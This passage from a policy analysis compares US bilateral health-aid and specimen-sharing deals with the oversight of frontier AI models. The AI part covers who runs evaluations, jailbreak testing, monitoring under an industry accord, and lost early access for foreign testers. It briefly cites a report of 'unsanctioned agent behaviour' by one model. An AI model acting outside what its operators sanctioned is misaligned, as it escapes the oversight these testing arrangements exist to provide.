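| American funding for laboratory supplies | $52.8 million | $34.3 million | $16.5 million |
| Laboratory workers paid by the United States | 900 | 684 | 0 |

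Surveillance is the only main item that the United States does not cut, but it receives about 1.5% of the total. The money is meant to train at least 30 field epidemiologists a year and to put up to $1 million into an emergency account. Much of the detection chain depends on other budget lines. The 900 laboratory workers include the motorbike riders and drivers who carry samples, and Uganda is to pay for 80% of the sample transport network by 2030. Part of a large, loosely defined budget for "strategic assistance" may also support laboratories and outbreak work, so total surveillance funding is unclear.

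If Uganda pays its share, combined spending will be higher in 2030 than in 2026. If it doesn't, the United States plans to reduce its own funding by two dollars for every dollar missing. If Uganda added only $70 million in 2028 instead of $121.2 million, the $51.2 million shortfall would cost it $102.4 million in 2029, nearly a third of the American funding planned for that year. A recession could easily cause such a shortfall, and Uganda would then lose outside money when it could least afford to replace it. Think Global Health lists Uganda among the countries whose promises outpace independent projections of their health spending.

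The agreements' outbreak duties follow the 7-1-7 target, which gives countries one day to notify the United States. The International Health Regulations allow three days to assess an event and notify WHO, so a ministry that used all its time under both would notify the United States up to two days before WHO.

Each government also agrees to get written consent before sharing information it receives from the other, unless the law requires disclosure. Uganda can still tell WHO or Kenya about its own outbreak, but an American official who learned of the outbreak from Uganda would normally need Uganda's consent before warning Kenya.

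*State Department revamps global health aid around bilateral deals* (Talcott, 2025), published before the strategy was released, described it as one of agreements with "enforceable terms". But under its own text, Uganda's memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations, so any enforcement has to come through the aid itself. The American money is subject to available funds, and either government can leave with 180 days' notice, half the notice the United States had to give WHO.

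Uganda and the United States have since signed an agreement to put the memorandum into practice, according to *Uganda and US Sign Strategic Objective Agreement* from Uganda's Ministry of Finance.

Congo's agreement is smaller, with $900 million from the United States and $300 million in extra Congolese spending over five years. KFF found that the American pledges to Congo and Uganda are 27% lower than what the United States provided over the previous five years. The two pledges total $2.62 billion, which implies about $3.6 billion in the earlier period. If both governments spent every extra dollar they promised, they would make up about nine tenths of the difference, before inflation. That is a lot to expect of Congo, which is fighting a war and an Ebola epidemic.

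### Thirty-six agreements and several refusals

By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed bilateral agreements, according to Think Global Health. The 35 agreements with known amounts are worth at least $26.7 billion, with about 40% of it due from the partner governments. KFF warns that some of the partners' figures may include spending they had already planned, so the real increase could be smaller. The count of countries is slightly uncertain because Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists the Philippines, which the Center for Global Development described as having no formal agreement.

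Twenty-five of the countries on that list are in Africa, and fourteen of them signed in December 2025. Health Policy Watch's *December Deals* describes the terms as aid in exchange for speedy information about outbreaks. Every agreement signed by the time of KFF's review includes health security.

The agreements appear to provide less funding than the old budgets did. Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026) estimates that American funding under 18 agreements will be 59% below its earlier level by 2030. This figure is approximate because the baseline mixes actual spending with budget requests. Think Global Health found that total spending also falls in 11 of the 20 agreements with yearly amounts, by nearly 19% on average, even if the partner government pays its full share. KFF's *Analysis of U.S. and Global Fund Funding Reductions in MOU Countries*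 shows that the Global Fund, the other main donor, is cutting its grants to the same countries.

In February 2026 Zambia and Zimbabwe rejected the US terms over control of health data and the conditions attached to the money, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Signs $1.2bn US Health Deal* (2026). Zambia signed in October, but only an unsigned draft is public, so it is hard to know whether its initial refusal won it better terms. Zimbabwe's talks ended without an agreement. South Africa never received an offer, although it has one of the world's largest HIV epidemics. Congo signed despite warnings from Africa CDC, according to the headline of Stratfor's *Kinshasa Signs $1.2B Health Deal With Trump Administration, Despite Africa CDC Warnings* (2026).

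Public Citizen sued the State Department for failing to release the agreements and related records under the US freedom of information law. By November 2026, 21 full texts were public, but none of the detailed plans for carrying out the agreements had appeared. Those plans were due by 1 October, after the governments missed a March deadline. The State Department has published some of the separate agreements on specimens but none of those on data.

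### Who gets the samples

The sharpest disputes are over specimens (samples of blood, tissue or virus) and the genetic sequences that laboratories read from them. Both have commercial as well as medical value because companies need them to develop tests, vaccines and drugs.

The State Department's opening template asked countries to commit for 25 years to sharing specimens within five days of detection. It also asked some countries to accept American approval of a drug or vaccine as sufficient for its emergency use in their territory. Writing for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, Syam and Munoz Tellez (2025) advised African governments in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* to refuse the terms on specimens and data and to negotiate together.

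Governments mostly negotiated alone, and their agreements differ. The State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Cameroon stays close to the template, while its 2025 agreement of the same name with Mozambique gives the Mozambican government more control.

| | American template | Cameroon | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for sharing | 5 days after detection | 5 days after an American request | 8 working days after a request, with national approval first |
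| Duration | 25 years | 10 years, renewable | 5 years |
| American organisations that may receive samples | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | Any that can develop tests or treatments |
| Notice to the country when samples are passed on | None | None | Written notice |

Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) compares seven of the specimen agreements and counts at least eleven countries that have signed one. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda gained written notice but gave up the limit on recipients. Kenya and Tanzania signed health agreements but say they did not sign specimen agreements. Kenya shares outbreak data on request if its regulators approve and the data relate to American-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. At least in these two cases, countries therefore obtained health agreements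 without accepting the specimen terms.

In return for Cameroon's samples, the United States promises to place Cameroon's request for any vaccine that a company develops "primarily" from them immediately after its own domestic need, and to try to match the price it pays itself. Many vaccines combine material from several sources, so the United States could argue that the condition is rarely met. The promise is weakest in a severe pandemic, when American demand alone might take the whole supply for months.

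Unlike Uganda's memorandum, Cameroon's specimen agreement is a binding international agreement. If the health memorandum behind it ended, Cameroon would have to give a year's notice to leave the specimen agreement, so it could owe specimens for a year after the American money stopped. Mozambique would have to give only 180 days' notice.

Health Policy Watch's *US Speeds Up Signing of Bilateral Health Agreements* says one aim of the agreements is to give American firms "exclusive access" to pathogen information. The texts with Cameroon and Mozambique do not go that far, since neither forbids the country to share ordinary samples with others. Under one exclusive term, however, Cameroon may not send any part of a sample to another country or outside body if the sample is too small to share with the United States. The agreement calls such cases exceptionally rare, but a quick burial can easily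 leave so little material. A foreign laboratory with the right test might be able to use a sample too small to divide.

### Four countries and one signal

An outbreak warning that reaches everybody is a global public good, but the bilateral agreements turn it into something one government supplies to another in return for aid.

Suppose A, B and C are poor neighbouring countries and F is a rich funder. Under pooled reporting, each country tells a central body about any outbreak, and that body tells the others. Under separate agreements, F signs with A and B, while C refuses the terms. As in Uganda's memorandum, A and B promise to notify F of outbreaks, F does not promise to notify them, and F may not share what it learns without consent. Assume that nobody gives consent or reports outbreaks by any other route.

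| Outbreak begins in | Warned under pooled reporting | Warned under separate agreements |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and F | F |
| B | A, C and F | F |
| C | A, B and F | Nobody |
| F | A, B and C | Nobody |

Pooled reporting delivers 12 warnings, while the separate agreements deliver two, both to F. The neighbours, who are likely to be infected first, receive none. F no longer hears about outbreaks in C, but it may hear from A and B a day or two sooner. That helps F to screen direct flights from A, but is less useful if a traveller crosses from A into C, where no doctor is looking for the disease, and flies to F from there.

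Filling the gaps with more bilateral agreements would require one for every pair of countries, each with duties on both sides. Four countries would need six agreements, and the 196 states bound by the International Health Regulations would need 19,110.

The regulations still apply to real countries, so those countries are not in the right-hand column. Uganda has to notify WHO of a serious outbreak whether or not it has told the United States. Adding bilateral reports to the pool should even help, since F learns more and nobody else has to learn less. The harm would come from gradual changes in what governments do.

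A ministry with a few trained officials and limited laboratory time will probably serve the partner that pays before the one that doesn't. It may also see less need to tell WHO early about clusters that fall short of the reporting threshold, though these provide much useful warning. American officials posted at WHO could pass on what CDC heard from other countries until their recall in 2025. Nobody has yet measured whether governments with bilateral agreements report to WHO later or less often than before. WHO's records of when it received each notification could help answer this.

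Governments had sought something in return for samples before these agreements existed. In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending viruses to WHO's influenza network. It objected that companies could use its samples to make vaccines without any guarantee that Indonesia would get them. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which tied the sharing of such viruses to a supply of vaccines and other products. The shared system had been taking samples from poor countries without guaranteeing them anything in return, and the framework fixed this only for pandemic influenza.

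### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to make a similar bargain for other diseases. Countries would share dangerous pathogens quickly, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot enter into force without it. At the July 2026 session, African and European governments backed competing models, and the session ended without an agreed text.

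Under the African proposal, samples and raw sequence data stay with the country that provides them or with a host it chooses. Researchers and companies must register with a WHO-run system and accept its terms before they get access, and each sample carries a permanent identifier so that others can trace its use. Manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO. In an emergency, they set aside 20% of what they produce, half as donations and half at cost, and WHO directs it to the countries with the greatest need, regardless of who supplied the samples.

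The two systems can coexist for notification, because a government can send the same message to Washington and Geneva, and for most genetic sequences, because a laboratory can copy them without limit. Public Citizen suggests that African governments agree to always share through common databases and seek matching terms from the United States. That could work if the United States cooperates, but Cameroon's agreement provides for using a public database when the American government requests it, and changing the text requires American consent.

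Conflict is more likely over access. A company that obtained a virus through WHO's system would have to set aside part of its production for other countries, but it could get the same virus from the American government under a bilateral agreement and owe nothing. If enough companies did this, less would be set aside and poor countries would lose their main reason to share through WHO. The United States is not taking part in the negotiations, so the new rules would not bind its government. A rule covering every company that sells a product made from a shared pathogen, however it obtained the sample, might close the gap, but the countries where those companies are based would have to enforce it.

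Cameroon and Mozambique also affirmed that taking part in any multilateral arrangement on sharing specimens "shall not prejudice" their compliance with the American agreement. If the annex required countries to withhold a virus until the recipient had accepted WHO's terms, and the United States asked Cameroon for it directly, Cameroon would still have to begin sending it within five days. If it refused, it could lose American health funding, whereas compliance with the Pandemic Agreement would depend on the goodwill of governments that had not yet received anything from it.

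## What the case implies for the oversight of AI

The disputes over specimens are about who may examine something dangerous and who is told the results. Governments now face a similar question about advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The public or independent organisations that test these models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, known as AI evaluation bodies, need access controlled by a handful of mostly American companies. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) briefly compares losing access to AI models to vaccine hoarding during the pandemic. Extending that comparison to disease surveillance is an inference from the health case, and it fits much better in some places than in others.

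### Who tests the models

In an evaluation, testers typically give the model tasks that could help someone do harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and record how often it succeeds. They also look for ways around the safeguards that make it refuse such tasks, which is called jailbreaking. Tests before release are the most useful because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back, but outsiders can run them only if the developer gives them early access. In the weeks before the American company Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it worked with US agencies, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private security organisations. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours attacking the model, according to the company's account in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

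The American evaluation body is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and had changed its name again by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the office conducts unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

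The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The $10 million is only slightly more than the United States once paid towards the measles laboratory network. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so, like the American centre, it tests unreleased models only with the developer's consent.

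The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This is an investigative power, not a routine right to test every model before release. Nine governments and the EU also launched an international network of evaluation bodies in November 2024 to share methods and run joint tests, but it has no treaty behind it, and membership doesn't give anyone the right to test a model.

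| Arrangement | Money | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre at NIST | $10 million a year | Executive decision and voluntary agreements | The administration, or a developer for its own models |
| US classified tests of cyber capabilities | Existing agency budgets | Executive order and voluntary participation | The president, or a developer for its own models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Government decision and developers' consent | The British government. A developer or the US government can also cut off access |
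| EU AI Office | EU budget | Statute | EU lawmakers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The companies' own spending | Voluntary pledge | Any company that signed |

### American dominance without American money

The United States is not the dominant funder of AI testing, although the comparison of budgets leaves out whatever American security agencies spend on classified work. If Congress stopped the centre's $10 million, the British institute could carry on, and developers do much of the testing themselves. American dominance comes from jurisdiction over the leading developers, and on 12 June 2026 the government showed how much power that gives it.

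That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond and switched both models off for everybody because it could not easily sort its customers by nationality.

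National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, against a specific advanced AI model. The restrictions were temporary.

In global health, the United States supplied resources but had little authority. In AI, Britain pays for its own testers, but the United States has authority over most of what they want to test. A foreign evaluation body can therefore lose its most important work even if its budget is intact, and a replacement donor would not help.

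### How American priorities moved

American policy on AI testing and on WHO changed on the same day. On 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, along with many others. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it that June and gave it a new mandate. The department complained in its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

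By March 2026 the centre had five areas of focus, according to a NIST presentation (2026), including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The area closest to testing models for danger was supporting the "secure deployment" of American AI. The centre's current duties also include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. One small office is therefore supposed to find out whether American models are dangerous and to defend them against foreign regulators, a conflict of interest similar to the State Department's over its famine forecasts.

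The government's interest in testing grew during 2026, so this was not a steady retreat. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under the order, none of this is to be read as a licensing requirement.

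The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order's coverage has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order leaves the funding unclear.

Outsiders cannot judge the process either. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

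Meanwhile the centre at NIST has had trouble keeping its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will shape the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, which is plausible for an office this small.

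The Associated Press's report that the centre had also stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST has announced a guide, under the centre's new name, to handling incidents during training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that a partner company published on 28 October. In August, Congress made the narrower complaint that the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. A public test helps other governments, but it does not replace results from models they cannot access.

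On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his term for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

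An outside auditor is useful if the company gives it enough access. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, which presumably leaves each company to choose its own. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. The reports go to company boards, and no government, American or foreign, is listed as a recipient. The accord does acknowledge that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

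### The five failures applied to AI

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift already under way in the provider's priorities, from safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards security against attacks. This could leave gaps. The classified tests in Trump's order measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could stay below the threshold. The centre at NIST covers biological risks, but its budget is very small.

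Free riding on American supply is harder to find. No government is known to have decided against building an evaluation body because the American one existed, and Britain built its own. If free riding develops, it is more likely to be on Britain, since a smaller country can read the British institute's published findings for free. That country would then depend on the institute for its information, and the institute would in turn depend on American companies.

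The comparison fits hidden dependence better. For most of the British institute's existence, its early access to Anthropic's models looked routine. Missing one model showed that this access depended on a choice somebody in the United States could reverse. Businesses discovered the same thing in June. National Law Review advised firms to search their internal tools for automatic connections to the suspended models, much as a health ministry might have searched for who was really paying its couriers.

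Leaving can be quick in AI too, as with the 90-minute deadline. Returning is much faster than in global health, because a developer can restore a tester's account in minutes. Rebuilding the staff takes longer. A tester who leaves a centre with no permanent director may be expensive to replace, because developers want to hire the same people. Pre-release tests missed in the meantime also cannot be made up once a model is released.

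In the remaining kind of failure, the provider stays and attaches conditions. There is no known case of the United States demanding a concession from a foreign government in return for giving that government's testers access. But it has the means to do so, and the centre's duty to resist foreign regulation gives it a motive. Trump's order also lets officials help developers select the trusted partners that get early access, and it contains no criteria for choosing them. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes a European proposal that anticipates the problem, a draft Cloud and AI Development Act that aims to keep the EU's access to important AI from depending on foreign states.

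### When a developer stops giving early access

This happened in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the British institute had not tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic declined to submit the model although similar American organisations had received it. The company had never left the institute out before, and it had not explained its reasons when ITPro published. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift.

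Six weeks later, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a different account from The Telegraph, in which the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and was now reversing the decision. The two accounts may describe the same decision. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week before ITPro's report, so any general ban either came later or did not cover every company. It matters who decided, because a company might change its mind if its British customers complained, whereas the American government can end access to every American developer's models at once. The five developers are therefore not independent sources of access.

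To see the effect of such a decision, suppose a developer gives American agencies a new model 30 days before release and gives foreign evaluators no early access. Suppose also, using invented figures, that British testers need 10 days to learn which kinds of software flaws the model exploits well, and that banks and hospitals then need 20 days to protect themselves. If the testers received the model when the American agencies did, banks and hospitals would be protected by the day of release. If the testers had to wait until release, that protection would come 30 days later, giving anyone who misuses the model a month's head start.

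If the release is restricted, as it was for Mythos 5.1, the immediate risk to outsiders is lower because few people can use the model. But the British testers may never examine it. They can test the developer's public version, but when it refuses a request, they learn only that the safeguard worked and little about what the model could do without it.

| What another government wants to know | With early access | Without early access |
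|---|---|---|
| Is a more capable model coming? | Weeks ahead | When the company announces it |
| What can it do with its safeguards off? | From its own tests | From the developer's account |
| Can people get around the safeguards? | Before release | After release, if the public can use it |
| Did the developer fix the problems testers found? | Testers can try again | Only the developer's word |

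American agencies might pass on a warning, but developers can attach confidentiality conditions to the access they give under Trump's order. As with Uganda's promise not to share American information without consent, what one government learns may not reach others. Countries with no evaluation body of their own also lose a source of warnings. Earlier in 2026 the British institute published an account, which any government could read, of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but it could offer no such independent warning about Mythos 5.1 before the launch.

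### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

American surveillance funding mostly went to detecting outbreaks in other countries. In AI, the United States is also home to the companies whose models pose the risk. Other governments are therefore in roughly the position they were in with China in January 2020, when they depended on what the country where the danger first appeared chose to disclose. China had a legal duty to report under the International Health Regulations, but no comparable treaty requires the United States to tell anyone that an American company has built a dangerous model.

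Because the United States is home to companies that build AI models, its government has conflicting motives for testing them. A model that can find software flaws threatens American banks and power grids, which gives the government a stronger selfish reason to pay for testing than it has to pay for disease surveillance in a village in Ituri. But it also wants American companies to sell their models abroad, and bad test results could hurt those sales. Its willingness to test may depend on whom the risk threatens. The government has built a classified process to measure cyber capabilities, which threaten American networks directly, but it might give much less attention to risks that fall mainly on foreigners.

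Testing AI also takes far less equipment in far fewer places than disease surveillance. It requires no cold chain or staff in remote districts, and a tester in London or Nairobi can examine a model over the internet once the developer provides an account. One competent evaluation can serve every country, provided that the testers share the result. AI testing therefore depends more on the best laboratory than on the weakest, which makes it cheaper to supply than disease surveillance and easier for one supplier to dominate.

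Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. This is how the American centre could assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If open models stay close behind the closed ones, foreign evaluators will be able to see, after a delay, what the closed models can do. Solicitors Journal describes how the United States tried to control exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because the software spread freely. According to the journal, the best AI models would be harder to spread, because developers run them as an online service that they can switch off, and because they usually need computers on the scale of a data centre.

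Confidentiality matters more in AI oversight than in health. An outbreak notice helps nearly everyone who reads it, but a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could teach someone to do the same. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering such details in federal systems makes those systems a target, and the same would be true of a shared international store. There is therefore a fair case for giving early access to few organisations, and no pooled system could copy WHO's practice of telling all its members. But a brief warning, such as "This model can break into common hospital software, and the developer has not yet fixed it", would help a health ministry without showing anyone how to break in.

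Finally, the institutions that oversee AI are young. The influenza network had 73 years of shared habits and common tests to help it through 2025, whereas the American AI centre has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026 alone. There is also no agreed measure of whether an evaluation body works, unlike for polio surveillance, so a country could lose much of its oversight without a visible change in any statistic. But because the institutions are young, there is still time to write the rules before many countries come to rely on informal access.

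### Remedies and what they would cost

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might attract a director willing to stay. That protection may be limited, since USAID was closed without an act of Congress, and authorising funding only allows Congress to provide it later. A legal duty to publish reports would probably help other countries more than a law that only establishes the centre, since a missing report is easy to notice. But a list of required tests written in 2026 could be useless two years later, so the law would have to require testing and leave the methods to the staff.

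Other proposals go further. One bill in Congress would require certain models to be evaluated before use. The Federation of American Scientists prefers to keep the current system and add independent assessors. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on developers' money. It accepts that another step would take time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Defense Department would still pay the centres, however, so the arrangement would protect much better against a developer's influence than against a president's.

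Pooled multi-year funding, one of the main remedies for WHO, would also be cheap for AI oversight. An institute the size of Britain's costs around $80 million a year, roughly a sixth of the American disease surveillance money lost in 2025, and ten governments could fund one with $8 million each. Countries such as Kenya would get a share in results they could not afford alone. But the British institute's problem in September was not a lack of money. A body with many members would also decide more slowly, and developers might refuse to show it an unreleased model if they did not trust every member. Pooling mainly protects against a budget cut by one member government.

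Duplicate testing capacity helped the influenza network get through 2025. A second or third AI evaluation body could likewise check the first one's results and carry on if a government closed that one. But each added body would compete for scarce specialists, take up the developer's time and add another place from which the model or its secrets could leak. Duplication would also protect less than it did for influenza, because flu laboratories receive viruses from more than a hundred countries, whereas a single American order could cut off several AI institutes' access.

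A legal right of access deals with that problem more directly. The EU has already created one, and Britain could make early testing a condition of selling an advanced model there. Developers might then release models later, or not at all if they decided that the market was not worth the trouble. Britain would have less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller. The right would also apply only to models on the domestic market, so it may not reach one that a company supplies only to American partners, and a company under an American export order could not obey both governments. To be dependable, the right would need American agreement, perhaps through a short treaty that exempts recognised evaluation bodies from export controls. The present administration has told its own centre to resist foreign regulation, but it might still accept such a treaty if it covered only testing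 and gave American testers the same access to foreign models.

Notice periods are the easiest remedy to adopt, but WHO's experience shows that they can be badly written. The United States had to give a year's notice, yet it did not keep paying or taking part during that year. A useful clause for AI would require the developer and its government to keep the testers' access open during the notice period. The period need not be as long as a year, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Ninety days' notice given on the day Fable 5 came out would have kept the British institute's access open for Mythos 5.1 and given it time to ask why the arrangement was ending.

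However, a developer sometimes has a good reason to cut off a tester immediately, for instance if someone has broken into the tester's computers, so the clause would need an exception for security emergencies. A government that wanted to leave early could then claim an emergency. This would be harder if the party claiming one had to describe it in writing and restore access within, say, two weeks unless an agreed outsider confirmed it. Without some such limit, the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June would have qualified for the exception, because its stated reason was national security.
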